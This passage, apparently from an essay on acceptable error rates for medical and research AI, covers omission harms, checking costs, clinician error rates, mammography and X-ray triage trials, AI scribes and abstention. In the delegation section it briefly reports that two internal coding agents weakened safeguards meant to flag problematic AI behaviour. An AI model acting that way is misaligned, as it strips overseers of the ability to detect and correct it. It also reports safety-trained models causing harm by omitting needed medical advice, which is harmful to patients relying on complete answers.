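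The study probably overstates omissions. The automated grader often marked an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues also warn that their rates apply to selected cases and do not show how often patients would be harmed.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to detect omissions, found the same imbalance in all six models, which had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by commission. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. The researchers had ranked it as one of the two models with the most safety training, and they expected such models to do little harm by commission but more by omission. Caution is not the only cause, though, since Llama 4 Maverick had the worst omission score (2.28) and was not one of those two. Claude Opus had the best omission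 score, but it was also the judge.

A developer that makes its chatbot say less to eliminate bad advice may therefore increase the total harm. Telling everyone to seek urgent care doesn't solve the problem either. In Wu and colleagues' simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection, sending the patient to the emergency room is inappropriate.

### Severity and reversibility

Wu and colleagues combined errors of different severity into one score by weighting mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. A system that makes 25 mild errors therefore loses more points than one that makes a single severe error. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of the models stable, not because patients or doctors had said that a severe harm was 24 times as bad as a mild one. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a hospital deciding whether to use a system would need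 weights that reflect how much each harm matters to its patients.

An error is also easier to tolerate if someone can undo it. In one NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, close monitoring and drugs to prevent another reaction.

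If holding the dose is the wrong choice, her doctors can give it later, although a delay carries its own risk when cancer has spread. They can also stop an infusion once it has begun, but they cannot undo a reaction that has already started. This difference is a reason to prefer the error that leaves more options open when the probabilities are uncertain.

Mistakes in written work are often easier to undo. OpenAI released a set of AI-produced mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The errors took time to find and fix, but they weren't permanent.

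### The chance of catching an error and the cost of checking

The error rate that matters to a patient is the one that remains after people or software have checked the work. A system that is wrong in 20% of cases produces two uncaught errors per 1,000 cases if checkers catch 99% of its errors, while a system that is wrong in 1% of cases produces ten if its work goes unchecked.

Some errors are hard to catch. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes tests in which models made a series of changes to documents, spreadsheets and code, with little human checking between steps. The models introduced "sparse but consequential errors". Someone who finds page after page of a long document correct may stop reading before reaching the one altered figure. Omissions in medical advice are hard to catch because, as Wu and colleagues point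 out, an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one to a reader who trusts it.

A second AI system can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the NOHARM tests, having a model review another model's plan worked better than having it review its own, by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

Checking can also do harm, so *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds two thresholds for deciding whether to order a test. Habbema's patient could have venography, an X-ray of the veins that can settle whether there is a clot, but Habbema assumed that it kills 0.2% of patients. If the doctor would otherwise leave the patient untreated, the test is worth this risk only if the probability of a clot is above 2.5%, because 8% of 2.5% is 0.2%. If the doctor would otherwise treat, the test is worth the risk only if the probability that there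 is no clot is above 20%, because 1% of 20% is also 0.2%. The doctor should therefore order the test only when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%, because outside that range even a perfectly accurate test does more harm than good.

Checking an AI's work usually takes somebody's time more than anything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. In October, the agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That was up from 23% in March, although the researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated.

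These agents are popular even though they fail more often than they succeed, which would make a medical device hard to sell. In a survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them. The question was hypothetical and OpenAI sells such agents, so this is weak evidence of the agents' exact value. The Rundown AI reported that researchers also complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. Still, a simple calculation shows why a 46% success rate can be useful.

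Suppose a task would take a researcher T hours, an agent succeeds with probability s, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes c hours. If the researcher redoes every failed task, delegating takes c + (1 − s) × T hours on average, so it saves time whenever c is less than s × T. For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, instructions and checking must take less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. If they take 20 minutes, the average time per task falls from 180 minutes to about 117.

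Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For a three-hour task, a 25% success rate would reduce the limit to 45 minutes.

This calculation leaves out the price of the agents, which was $2,400 a day for the median researcher at list prices. It also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, which may be too pessimistic. The 46% includes only tasks that agents finished without help, and some of the others may have needed just a correction. In an earlier report in September, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

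A more serious omission is that checks sometimes miss failures. Suppose the researcher's 20-minute check misses one failure in 20. Delegating the three-hour task then no longer saves time overall if each missed failure wastes more than about 42 hours of work. A bug that ruins a chart will probably waste less than that, but some failures in AI research do far more harm. EconoTimes also reported that two of OpenAI's internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

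In medicine, a missed error can kill a patient, and checking may also be slow. Abridge's Asawa said that checking a clinical answer is about as hard as producing one. If that's right, and someone has to check every answer fully, delegating saves no time even at a 99% success rate. The AI could still be worth using if it improves the answer, as it did for the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study. But a hospital that buys it to save time has to find a faster way to check or accept that some answers will go unchecked.

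### The number of uses and who bears the loss

According to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 43 million patients in the United States ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. If each asked one question a month and one answer in 100,000 caused severe harm, 430 people would be severely harmed every month. A clinic with the same rate of harm and 5,000 consultations a year would severely harm one patient about every 20 years, and might never notice a pattern.

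A larger number of users makes an error more worth fixing, but does not by itself make the error rate less acceptable, because the benefits grow at the same pace. Removing a fault that harms one user in 100,000 could be a poor use of money for a single clinic but an obvious priority for a company with millions of users. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake everywhere at once, whereas a doctor who misremembers a dose endangers only their own patients.

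The person who decides to use a system may not be the one harmed by its errors. When an OpenAI researcher delegates a task and the agent fails, the researcher is usually the one who loses time. When a hospital installs software to save staff time, the hospital benefits, but the software's errors may injure patients. A hospital that counted only its own losses would set H too low and accept too many errors.

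Losses can also fall unevenly among patients. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* raises the concern that people with limited health literacy or little formal education may receive systematically worse advice. They may also be less able to recognise a bad answer.

### Fairness and rights

Adding up expected harms and benefits can conceal this kind of unfairness. The 1,000 people in the earlier example might belong to two groups. Group X has 800 people, 8 of them ill, and the test detects all 8. Group Y has 200 people, 2 of them ill, and the test misses both. Each group has 99 false alarms. Overall sensitivity and specificity are still 80%, and the net benefit at a threshold of 2% is still about 4 per 1,000 people.

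But all the benefit goes to group X. In the units of the earlier example, X gains about 6 (8 people found, minus 99 / 49 for the false alarms), while Y loses about 2. On average, people in Y would be better off if the hospital had never bought the test. A second objection is that people may have a right to refuse a test or treatment, even one that does more good than harm overall, or to know that software is making the decision.

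Calculating net benefit for each group separately partly solves this problem. Here it would show that the hospital should stop using the test on group Y, which would raise total net benefit from about 4 to about 6 and spare Y the false alarms. Refusing to calculate would not have protected anyone, since without the test all ten ill people would go undiagnosed. However, the two ill people in Y would still go untreated while those in X got help. The hospital cannot use the calculation to decide how much to spend on a test that works for Y, or whether X should have to wait until that test is available.

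Decision analysis was never meant to answer that question alone. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) notes that clinical applications of decision theory have mainly concerned individual choices, and places group decisions under moral philosophy and welfare economics. When the same patient bears both the harm and the benefit, the patient's own values can determine H and B. For example, a BRCA1 mutation greatly increases the risk of breast cancer, and a woman who has one may consider having both breasts removed as a precaution. Two women with the same risk can reasonably make opposite choices, because the operation would harm them in different ways. Habbema wrote that doctors and patients must adapt the results, "sometimes radically", when the analysis leaves out something important.

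A hospital that uses one system for everyone cannot as easily set a separate threshold for each patient. It can still treat rights as limits, for example by requiring consent or ruling out a system that makes any group worse off, and then compare the remaining options by expected harm. The objection therefore shows that a favourable total is not enough to justify an error rate, but the hospital still needs the total to tell whether a permitted system helps patients more than it harms them.

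## What error rates medicine accepts in practice

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed onto the market a test that misses one sick person in eight and works without a doctor interpreting the result. The FDA therefore did not treat errors in healthcare as too harmful to allow products that are only mostly right. Whether that was reckless depends partly on how often doctors themselves miss illness.

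### How often clinicians are wrong

Researchers often measure diagnostic error by rereading medical records. In 2024 Andrew Auerbach and colleagues published a review of 2,428 patients who had died or moved to intensive care at 29 US academic hospitals. Two trained clinicians read each record and judged that 23% of the patients had a missed or delayed diagnosis. The rate among all hospital patients is probably lower, since the study picked people whose condition had worsened. The rate also varies greatly by disease. In 2023 David Newman-Toker and colleagues pooled earlier studies and estimated that US clinicians miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 17.5% of strokes.

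Another method is to give doctors cases with known diagnoses. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which physicians reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 55% of emergency cases, compared with 67% for an OpenAI model. A doctor on duty can order another test or keep someone overnight, and can often tell without a diagnosis that a patient is too ill to go home, so the result does not mean that emergency departments fail 45% of their patients.

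Figures for breast screening are firmer because researchers can wait and see who develops cancer. They count interval cancers, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that two radiologists reading each scan without AI found 73.8% of cancers. The German screening programme, which also uses two readers, detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

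*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports an equivalent figure of only 43.7%. It used 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in the UK's National Health Service. The figure covers only the first reader, and follow-up lasted 39 months, so British radiologists are not necessarily worse. Some of the cancers that appeared in that time may have been invisible, or may not have existed, on the day of the scan. The same is true of some interval cancers in Sweden and Germany, so these percentages overstate how often a radiologist overlooked something.

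Doctors make mistakes in their notes too. In 2020 Sigall Bell and colleagues published a survey of about 22,900 US patients who had read notes on their own visits. About 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. Patients can misjudge what belongs in a note, but they are likely to notice if it lists a symptom they never had. Spoken reports also have gaps, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are particularly common when staff present intensive care patients to one another.

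Medicine tolerates these error rates, which nobody chose, because the alternative is usually no diagnosis, screening or notes. They are therefore weak evidence that anyone would knowingly approve a new product that performs equally badly. But a regulator that clears an autonomous test has to decide in advance how many errors it will allow.

### The first autonomous eye test

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can lead to blindness. A system called IDx-DR photographs both eyes in a family doctor's office and reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be retested in 12 months. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, the first time it had let an AI system make a diagnostic decision of this kind without a clinician interpreting the images.

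Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and colleagues had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They set targets beforehand of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and compared the system's results with a specialist centre's grading of more detailed images. The system met both targets, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, but gave a false all-clear to about one in eight people who had the disease. The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the target.

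A miss rate of one in eight is easier to accept here than it would be for strokes, because the disease usually progresses slowly and next year's test may catch what this year's missed. If the errors were independent, the system would miss the same person twice only 1.6% of the time (0.128² ≈ 0.016). They probably aren't, because an eye that is hard to photograph one year will often be hard to photograph the next, but a second test still helps. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, whom people with diabetes are supposed to see regularly anyway.

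The FDA continued this approach, clearing a competitor, Eyenuk's EyeArt, in 2020 and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in 2022. In 2024 it cleared a version of AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera. All of these systems do one narrow task and send the patients they flag to a specialist. They fit two of the meanings of "80/20" because they are right most of the time and leave the harder work to specialists.

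### Mammography with and without AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the best test so far of what happens when AI takes over part of a working medical service. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the software's marks to help them.

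The trial's design specified how much extra error was acceptable. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. At the control group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, that would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The researchers were willing to risk that because AI might save radiologists a great deal of time.

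The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the control group. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the results rule out an increase above the margin but do not establish a decrease. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) overstates this result by presenting the 12% difference as a reduction achieved by AI.

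With AI, sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI also cut the work of reading scans by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Screening with AI still misses about one cancer in five, but it is an improvement on the method it would replace.

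The rise in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, though, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers raises it too. The position paper gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 after screening with AI. The other 1.2 may include overdiagnosed cancers and tumours that would have shown up in a later screening round. Finding the latter early could help. The panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Both findings are encouraging,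 but the results of later screening rounds would be better evidence.

The researchers handed over the work in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that they used an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women to check that detection had not fallen. The analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups.

This decision required more than a good score on old scans. In the British study, Google's mammography software had a sensitivity of 54.1% on stored scans, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% compared with 95.2%). When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a woman, because the new scans differed enough from the old ones.

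### MAI-DxO and simulated patients

The comparison with physicians looks even more favourable to AI in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, receives each case in stages. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who together decide what to ask the patient, what to look for in the examination and which tests to order (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). It updates its list of possible diagnoses after each result and stops when it settles on one.

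EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO named the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% on these cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

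On the second set, MAI-DxO was an 80/20 system, with 80% of its answers correct, and it beat the doctors by 33 percentage points. If a real emergency department had to choose between those two scores, it would be hard to defend rejecting MAI-DxO on the grounds that 80% isn't good enough.

Nobody faces that choice yet, because simulated cases leave out much of what makes errors dangerous. In the benchmark, as Microsoft first described it in 2025, a language model with the case file answers questions about the patient and makes up a plausible result for any test the published case didn't mention. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and get worse while they wait. The benchmark's hard cases also include no patients who are healthy or have a trivial complaint. It therefore can't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold, which a doctor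 who sees 30 people a day needs to know.

The comparison also favoured MAI-DxO because Microsoft tested it against individual physicians, whereas a hospital would normally send such puzzling cases to specialists, who often work in teams. The scores do not measure treatment or how the patients would have fared. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments, but has given no start date.

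Accurate systems can also order too many tests. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Needless tests waste money and can lead to false alarms and further procedures. Microsoft did take cost into account, and a cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81% on the hard cases at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems, although these, too, are costs of simulated tests.

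### Errors in AI scribes' notes

Independent studies of AI scribes, Abridge's original product, have found many errors, although Lee spoke of evaluations that allow zero. A product can pass an evaluation that allows no errors of a specific kind, such as adding a drug that nobody mentioned, and still make other mistakes.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians checked 356 of 7,545 draft notes for four types of error. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they checked, hallucinations (invented content) in 11.5%, content that should have been left out in 9.3% and biased language in 1.1%. They also rated the harm each error could do if left uncorrected, on a scale from 0 to 5. Of the 142 errors, 119 scored between 1 and 3, so at most 23 scored higher.

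Medical residents who checked 44 drafts from two scribe products counted 127 errors, or 2.9 per note, compared with about 0.4 per note in the pilot. Only 13 of the 44 drafts had no errors. Part of the gap arises because the pilot's form recorded only whether each type of error was present, so five omissions in one note counted as one. The pilot's physicians were also grading drafts during working clinics, while the residents were specifically assigned to find mistakes.

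Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to 31%, according to *The ambient AI scribe illusion* (2026), an opinion piece in The American Bazaar. It criticizes vendors for advertising satisfaction scores and adoption rates without clearly disclosing how often their notes are wrong. A vendor that disclosed its error rate could still choose a flattering definition. *Beyond human ears* notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. If a hospital compares one vendor's 1% with a rival's 10%, the gap might reflect different definitions more than different product quality.

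These studies do not compare AI scribes with doctors, who also write faulty notes. A study in the US Veterans Health Administration did, using notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote on the same five standardised primary care cases. HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) reports that 30 people rated the notes, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The human note takers may have had more time and fewer distractions than a doctor at the end of a long clinic, so the comparison probably makes everyday human notes look better than they are. Hospitals still bought AI scribes without waiting for them to write better notes than people.

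Buyers of AI scribes mainly wanted to save doctors time, and they rely on the doctor to correct the draft. None of these studies measured how many errors remained after the doctor signed. Omissions are the most likely to remain. Maxim Topaz, who studies the risks of scribes, told The Hospitalist that they are by far the most common type of error and are harder to spot than invented details. A scribe also cannot record what nobody says aloud, such as a swelling that the doctor feels but does not mention.

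The inventions that do occur can be alarming. Topaz told Medical Economics (2025) about notes recording physical examinations that never took place. Yet evaluators can still consider a note with errors good enough. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left something out at least once, but evaluators rated the notes from three as excellent and those from the other three as good.

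### What patients and doctors say they would accept

People tend to hold AI to a higher standard than clinicians. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need urgent referral, doing the same for patients with sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. Respondents read how well people currently perform each task, then gave the largest number of cases that an AI system should be allowed to miss or to refer needlessly.

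In the chest pain example, a nurse refers 84 of 100 real emergencies, but also 66 of 100 people who don't need a referral. Physicians wanted AI to catch 95 of the 100 emergencies, and the general public wanted it to catch all of them. Both groups wanted AI to refer no more than 50 of the 100 people who didn't need a referral. The table shows what these answers would mean for 1,000 patients if 100 of them have a real emergency.

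| Standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 84% | 34% | 16 | 594 | 39% |
| AI, as physicians require | 95% | 50% | 5 | 450 | 55% |
| AI, as the public requires | 100% | 50% | 0 | 450 | 55% |

Both groups would therefore accept a system that misclassifies 45% of these patients, as long as nearly all its mistakes are needless referrals. They would reject one with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity because it would miss 20 emergencies, even though it would be right far more often. Specificity matters as much as sensitivity, because a useless system can still reach 100% sensitivity. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson says a developer could "just make it say that everyone is sick".

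Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, and those who did may have stronger views on AI than those who didn't. The questionnaire also gave people the human score before asking them to name their own, which may have encouraged them to choose a better one. Respondents didn't have to give up anything for higher accuracy.

Respondents to a small Danish poll also wanted AI to make fewer errors than people, though they set a less strict standard. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, staff at a hospital radiology department said what error rates they would accept from people and from AI in reports on knee arthritis. The 44 answers averaged 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. The poll took place at one morning conference and included secretaries as well as radiologists, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between them.

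Surveys that force people to make trade-offs are more informative. In December 2024, researchers asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of hypothetical medical visits that differed in six features, including how well the AI performed and whether a clinician was present. The AI's performance affected their choices more than a clinician's presence did. AI that performed at or above specialist level raised the probability that people would choose a visit by up to 32.5%, while a clinician's presence raised it by 18.4%, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*.

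Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, put actual error rates into such a survey. Macular disease damages the centre of the retina, and patients with the "wet" form need regular scans to decide when to inject the next dose of a drug. Readers of a patient charity's newsletter ranked 13 scenarios that varied in who read the scan first, whether someone checked the result, how quickly it came back and whether the error rate was 5%, 10% or 20%. The researchers then calculated how much each feature added to or took away from a scenario's appeal:

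| Feature | Effect on appeal |
|---|---|
| 5% error rate | +0.86 |
| 10% error rate | +0.07 |
| 20% error rate | −0.93 |
| No second reader | −1.65 |
| AI as second reader | +0.74 |
| Human as second reader | +0.90 |

Patients disliked a 20% error rate, but they disliked the lack of a check even more. On average, these patients would have preferred a reader with a 20% error rate and a human check (a combined score of about −0.03) to an unchecked reader with a 5% error rate (−0.79). They hardly cared whether the first reader was a person or an AI system, and they valued an AI check nearly as much as a human one.

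It isn't clear whether respondents took the error rate to apply before or after the check. Their preference may have been sensible if they thought it applied before, since a good checker could bring 20% below 5%. If they thought it applied after, they were accepting more errors for the reassurance of a check. The sample was also small and self-selected. Of the 374 people who responded, 181 finished the ranking, and several said it was too difficult. Even so, the result fits with hospitals tolerating scribes' errors because somebody reads the draft.

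### Which comparator AI should have to beat

People who agree on a system's error rate can still disagree on whether it is acceptable, because they judge it against different standards. There are good arguments for both lenient and strict ones.

The argument for accepting AI that only matches clinicians is that it still frees up their time. If software makes as many mistakes as a radiologist, using it doesn't reduce accuracy for patients, and the radiologist can see someone who would otherwise have waited. MASAI's margin was based on this reasoning. But AI could be compared with the average clinician or the best one. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed said that an AI system's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard almost every dermatologist would fail to meet.

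Requiring AI to beat clinicians, as the Swedish respondents did, provides a safety margin. The British mammography study had to reset its threshold, which suggests that software may do worse in a clinic than in its test. Software may also make errors that no doctor would, and colleagues have less practice catching those. But the margin can also harm patients. Suppose an AI system missed 10 of 100 chest pain emergencies, while the nurse missed 16, and it raised no more false alarms than the nurse. Both groups of Swedish respondents would reject it, and six more people with an emergency would go without urgent care. The margin is justified only if there is a real chance that the system's advantage would disappear in use, and a trial in the clinic is a better way to find that out than a stricter target.

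For some patients, the alternative to an AI system is no care at all. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. For someone who would otherwise go unexamined, a test that catches 87% of disease is a large improvement, even if a specialist would catch more. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* says in its introduction that even modest accuracy can be valuable if it expands access to care. Comparison with no care is the most lenient standard and the easiest to abuse. A clinic could introduce a mediocre system for people without a doctor and then employ fewer doctors once it was in place. The comparison is fair only for patients who would get no care without the system, and only for as long as that remains true.

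Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argue in *AI vs doctors* that the goal should be to make good doctors better, not to see whether AI can beat them. On that view, studies should compare care with AI to care without it. The MASAI mammography trial did this and the MAI-DxO study did not, which is one reason to trust MASAI's result more as a guide to practice, although its gain was much smaller. This standard does not suit a product like IDx-DR, which is designed for use when no doctor is available to make the diagnosis.

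Lee's position is closest to the remaining standard, that errors should be near zero. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interviews and similar studies, reports that some participants held AI in general to this standard, saying it should work "flawlessly". Researchers in the same review distrusted very high accuracy, presumably because a near-perfect score often means that something is wrong with how the AI was tested. Requiring near-zero error in diagnosis would have kept the eye test off the market and stopped AI-supported screening, leaving women with a method that finds fewer cancers.

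The standard makes much more sense for errors that are grave and easy to prevent. If a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, a simple automatic check can stop software from recommending penicillin. Neither benefits to other patients nor the fact that tired doctors sometimes make the same mistake would justify leaving that check out. The first premise is true of errors like this one, but not of missing an early tumour that two radiologists also failed to see.

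## Letting AI take the easy cases and people the hard ones

A system that is right 80% of the time overall may be right almost every time on some of its cases. If it can identify those cases, a hospital can let it handle them and give clinicians the rest. This is the third meaning of "80/20". Whether patients benefit depends on how well the system recognises the cases it would get wrong, and on how well clinicians perform when they are left with the hard cases.

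### How a confidence cut-off divides the work

Passing a case to a person instead of answering it is called abstention. It requires a system that attaches a confidence score to every answer. The hospital chooses a cut-off, and the system keeps the cases that score above it and passes on the rest. Staff can test the cut-off on old cases with known answers, measuring the system's coverage (the share of cases it keeps) and its error rate on the cases it keeps. Raising the cut-off reduces coverage, and it also reduces the error rate if answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct.

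Suppose an AI system is 80% accurate over 1,000 cases but 99% accurate on the 600 it is surest of. It makes 6 errors in those 600, so its other 194 errors must be among the remaining 400, where it is right barely half the time. The hospital gives those 400 to clinicians, who get 5% of them wrong, or 20 cases. Together they make 26 errors in 1,000 cases:

Total error = (0.6 × 1%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 2.6%

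Clinicians who handled all 1,000 cases with a 5% error rate would make 50 errors. The split would roughly halve that number if clinicians were just as accurate on the cases the AI passes on, but those cases may also be hard for people. If clinicians get 10% of them wrong, they make 40 errors and the overall error rate rises to 4.6%.

If clinicians make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 40 of those are in the 400 hard cases, they make only 10 in the 600 easy ones. Giving the easy cases to the AI then prevents just four errors per 1,000 cases. The main benefit is that clinicians have 60% fewer cases to see. If they made only three errors in the easy cases, the split would slightly increase the number of errors.

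Leaving workload aside, a hospital should give a case to a clinician whenever the clinician is more likely than the AI to get it right. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published a system called CoDoC that learns to identify these cases from the AI's scores and clinicians' past decisions. On stored British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But the clinicians had made those decisions while reading a normal mix of scans, and they might do worse if they read only difficult ones.

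### Models that guess when they do not know

If the confidence scores in the example were random, the AI's 600 cases would contain about 120 errors instead of 6, and the total error rate would be 14%. This is a danger with language models, because most of the models in Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests were no better than chance at flagging their own failures.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a related weakness with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

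Suppose a hospital can choose between two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the other 400, giving 236 wrong answers and sending 164 questions to clinicians. The second guesses on only 4%, giving 16 wrong answers and sending 384 questions to clinicians. If clinicians get 5% of their questions wrong, the total error rate is about 24% with the first model and 3.5% with the second.

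A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0%, so the hospital also needs to know how often a model declines questions it could have answered. The test covers facts, and a model that admits it doesn't know a date may still be overconfident about a treatment. Still, the range from 4% to 59% shows that some leading models are much better suited to this arrangement than others.

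### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Software that reads X-rays is easier to use this way because it can score every image, and its maker can test cut-offs on thousands of old images. Chest X-rays are an obvious place to start because most screening films are normal and radiologists are scarce. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) put the UK's radiologist shortfall at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

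The largest trial of this approach under working conditions ran in Moscow from May to September 2024. Three commercial products sorted 575,549 screening images into "normal" and "not normal". The researchers set them to maximum sensitivity so that anything unusual, even an age-related change, would go to a radiologist. Vasilev reports in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* that the software classed 54.8% of the images as normal and made a clinically significant error in 0.05% of cases.

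That 0.05% is a share of all images, including those a radiologist would read anyway. All 290 significant misses were among the roughly 315,000 images the software cleared, so somebody with a cleared image had a 0.09% risk of a significant miss, or about 1 in 1,090.

A British study reported the same overall figure but a higher risk for people whose X-rays were cleared. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a silent trial at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites, in which the software analysed live cases without affecting care. It classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses. That is 0.05% of all the X-rays but 0.25% of the cleared ones, or 1 in 400.

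The risk for a cleared patient also depends on how common disease is among the people examined. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, including their own from Moscow, in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they list for four of those studies.

| Setting | Images | Share cleared | Share of cleared images that were abnormal | Share of abnormal images that the software cleared |
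|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Healthcare sites in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33.3% |
| Hospital patients in Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

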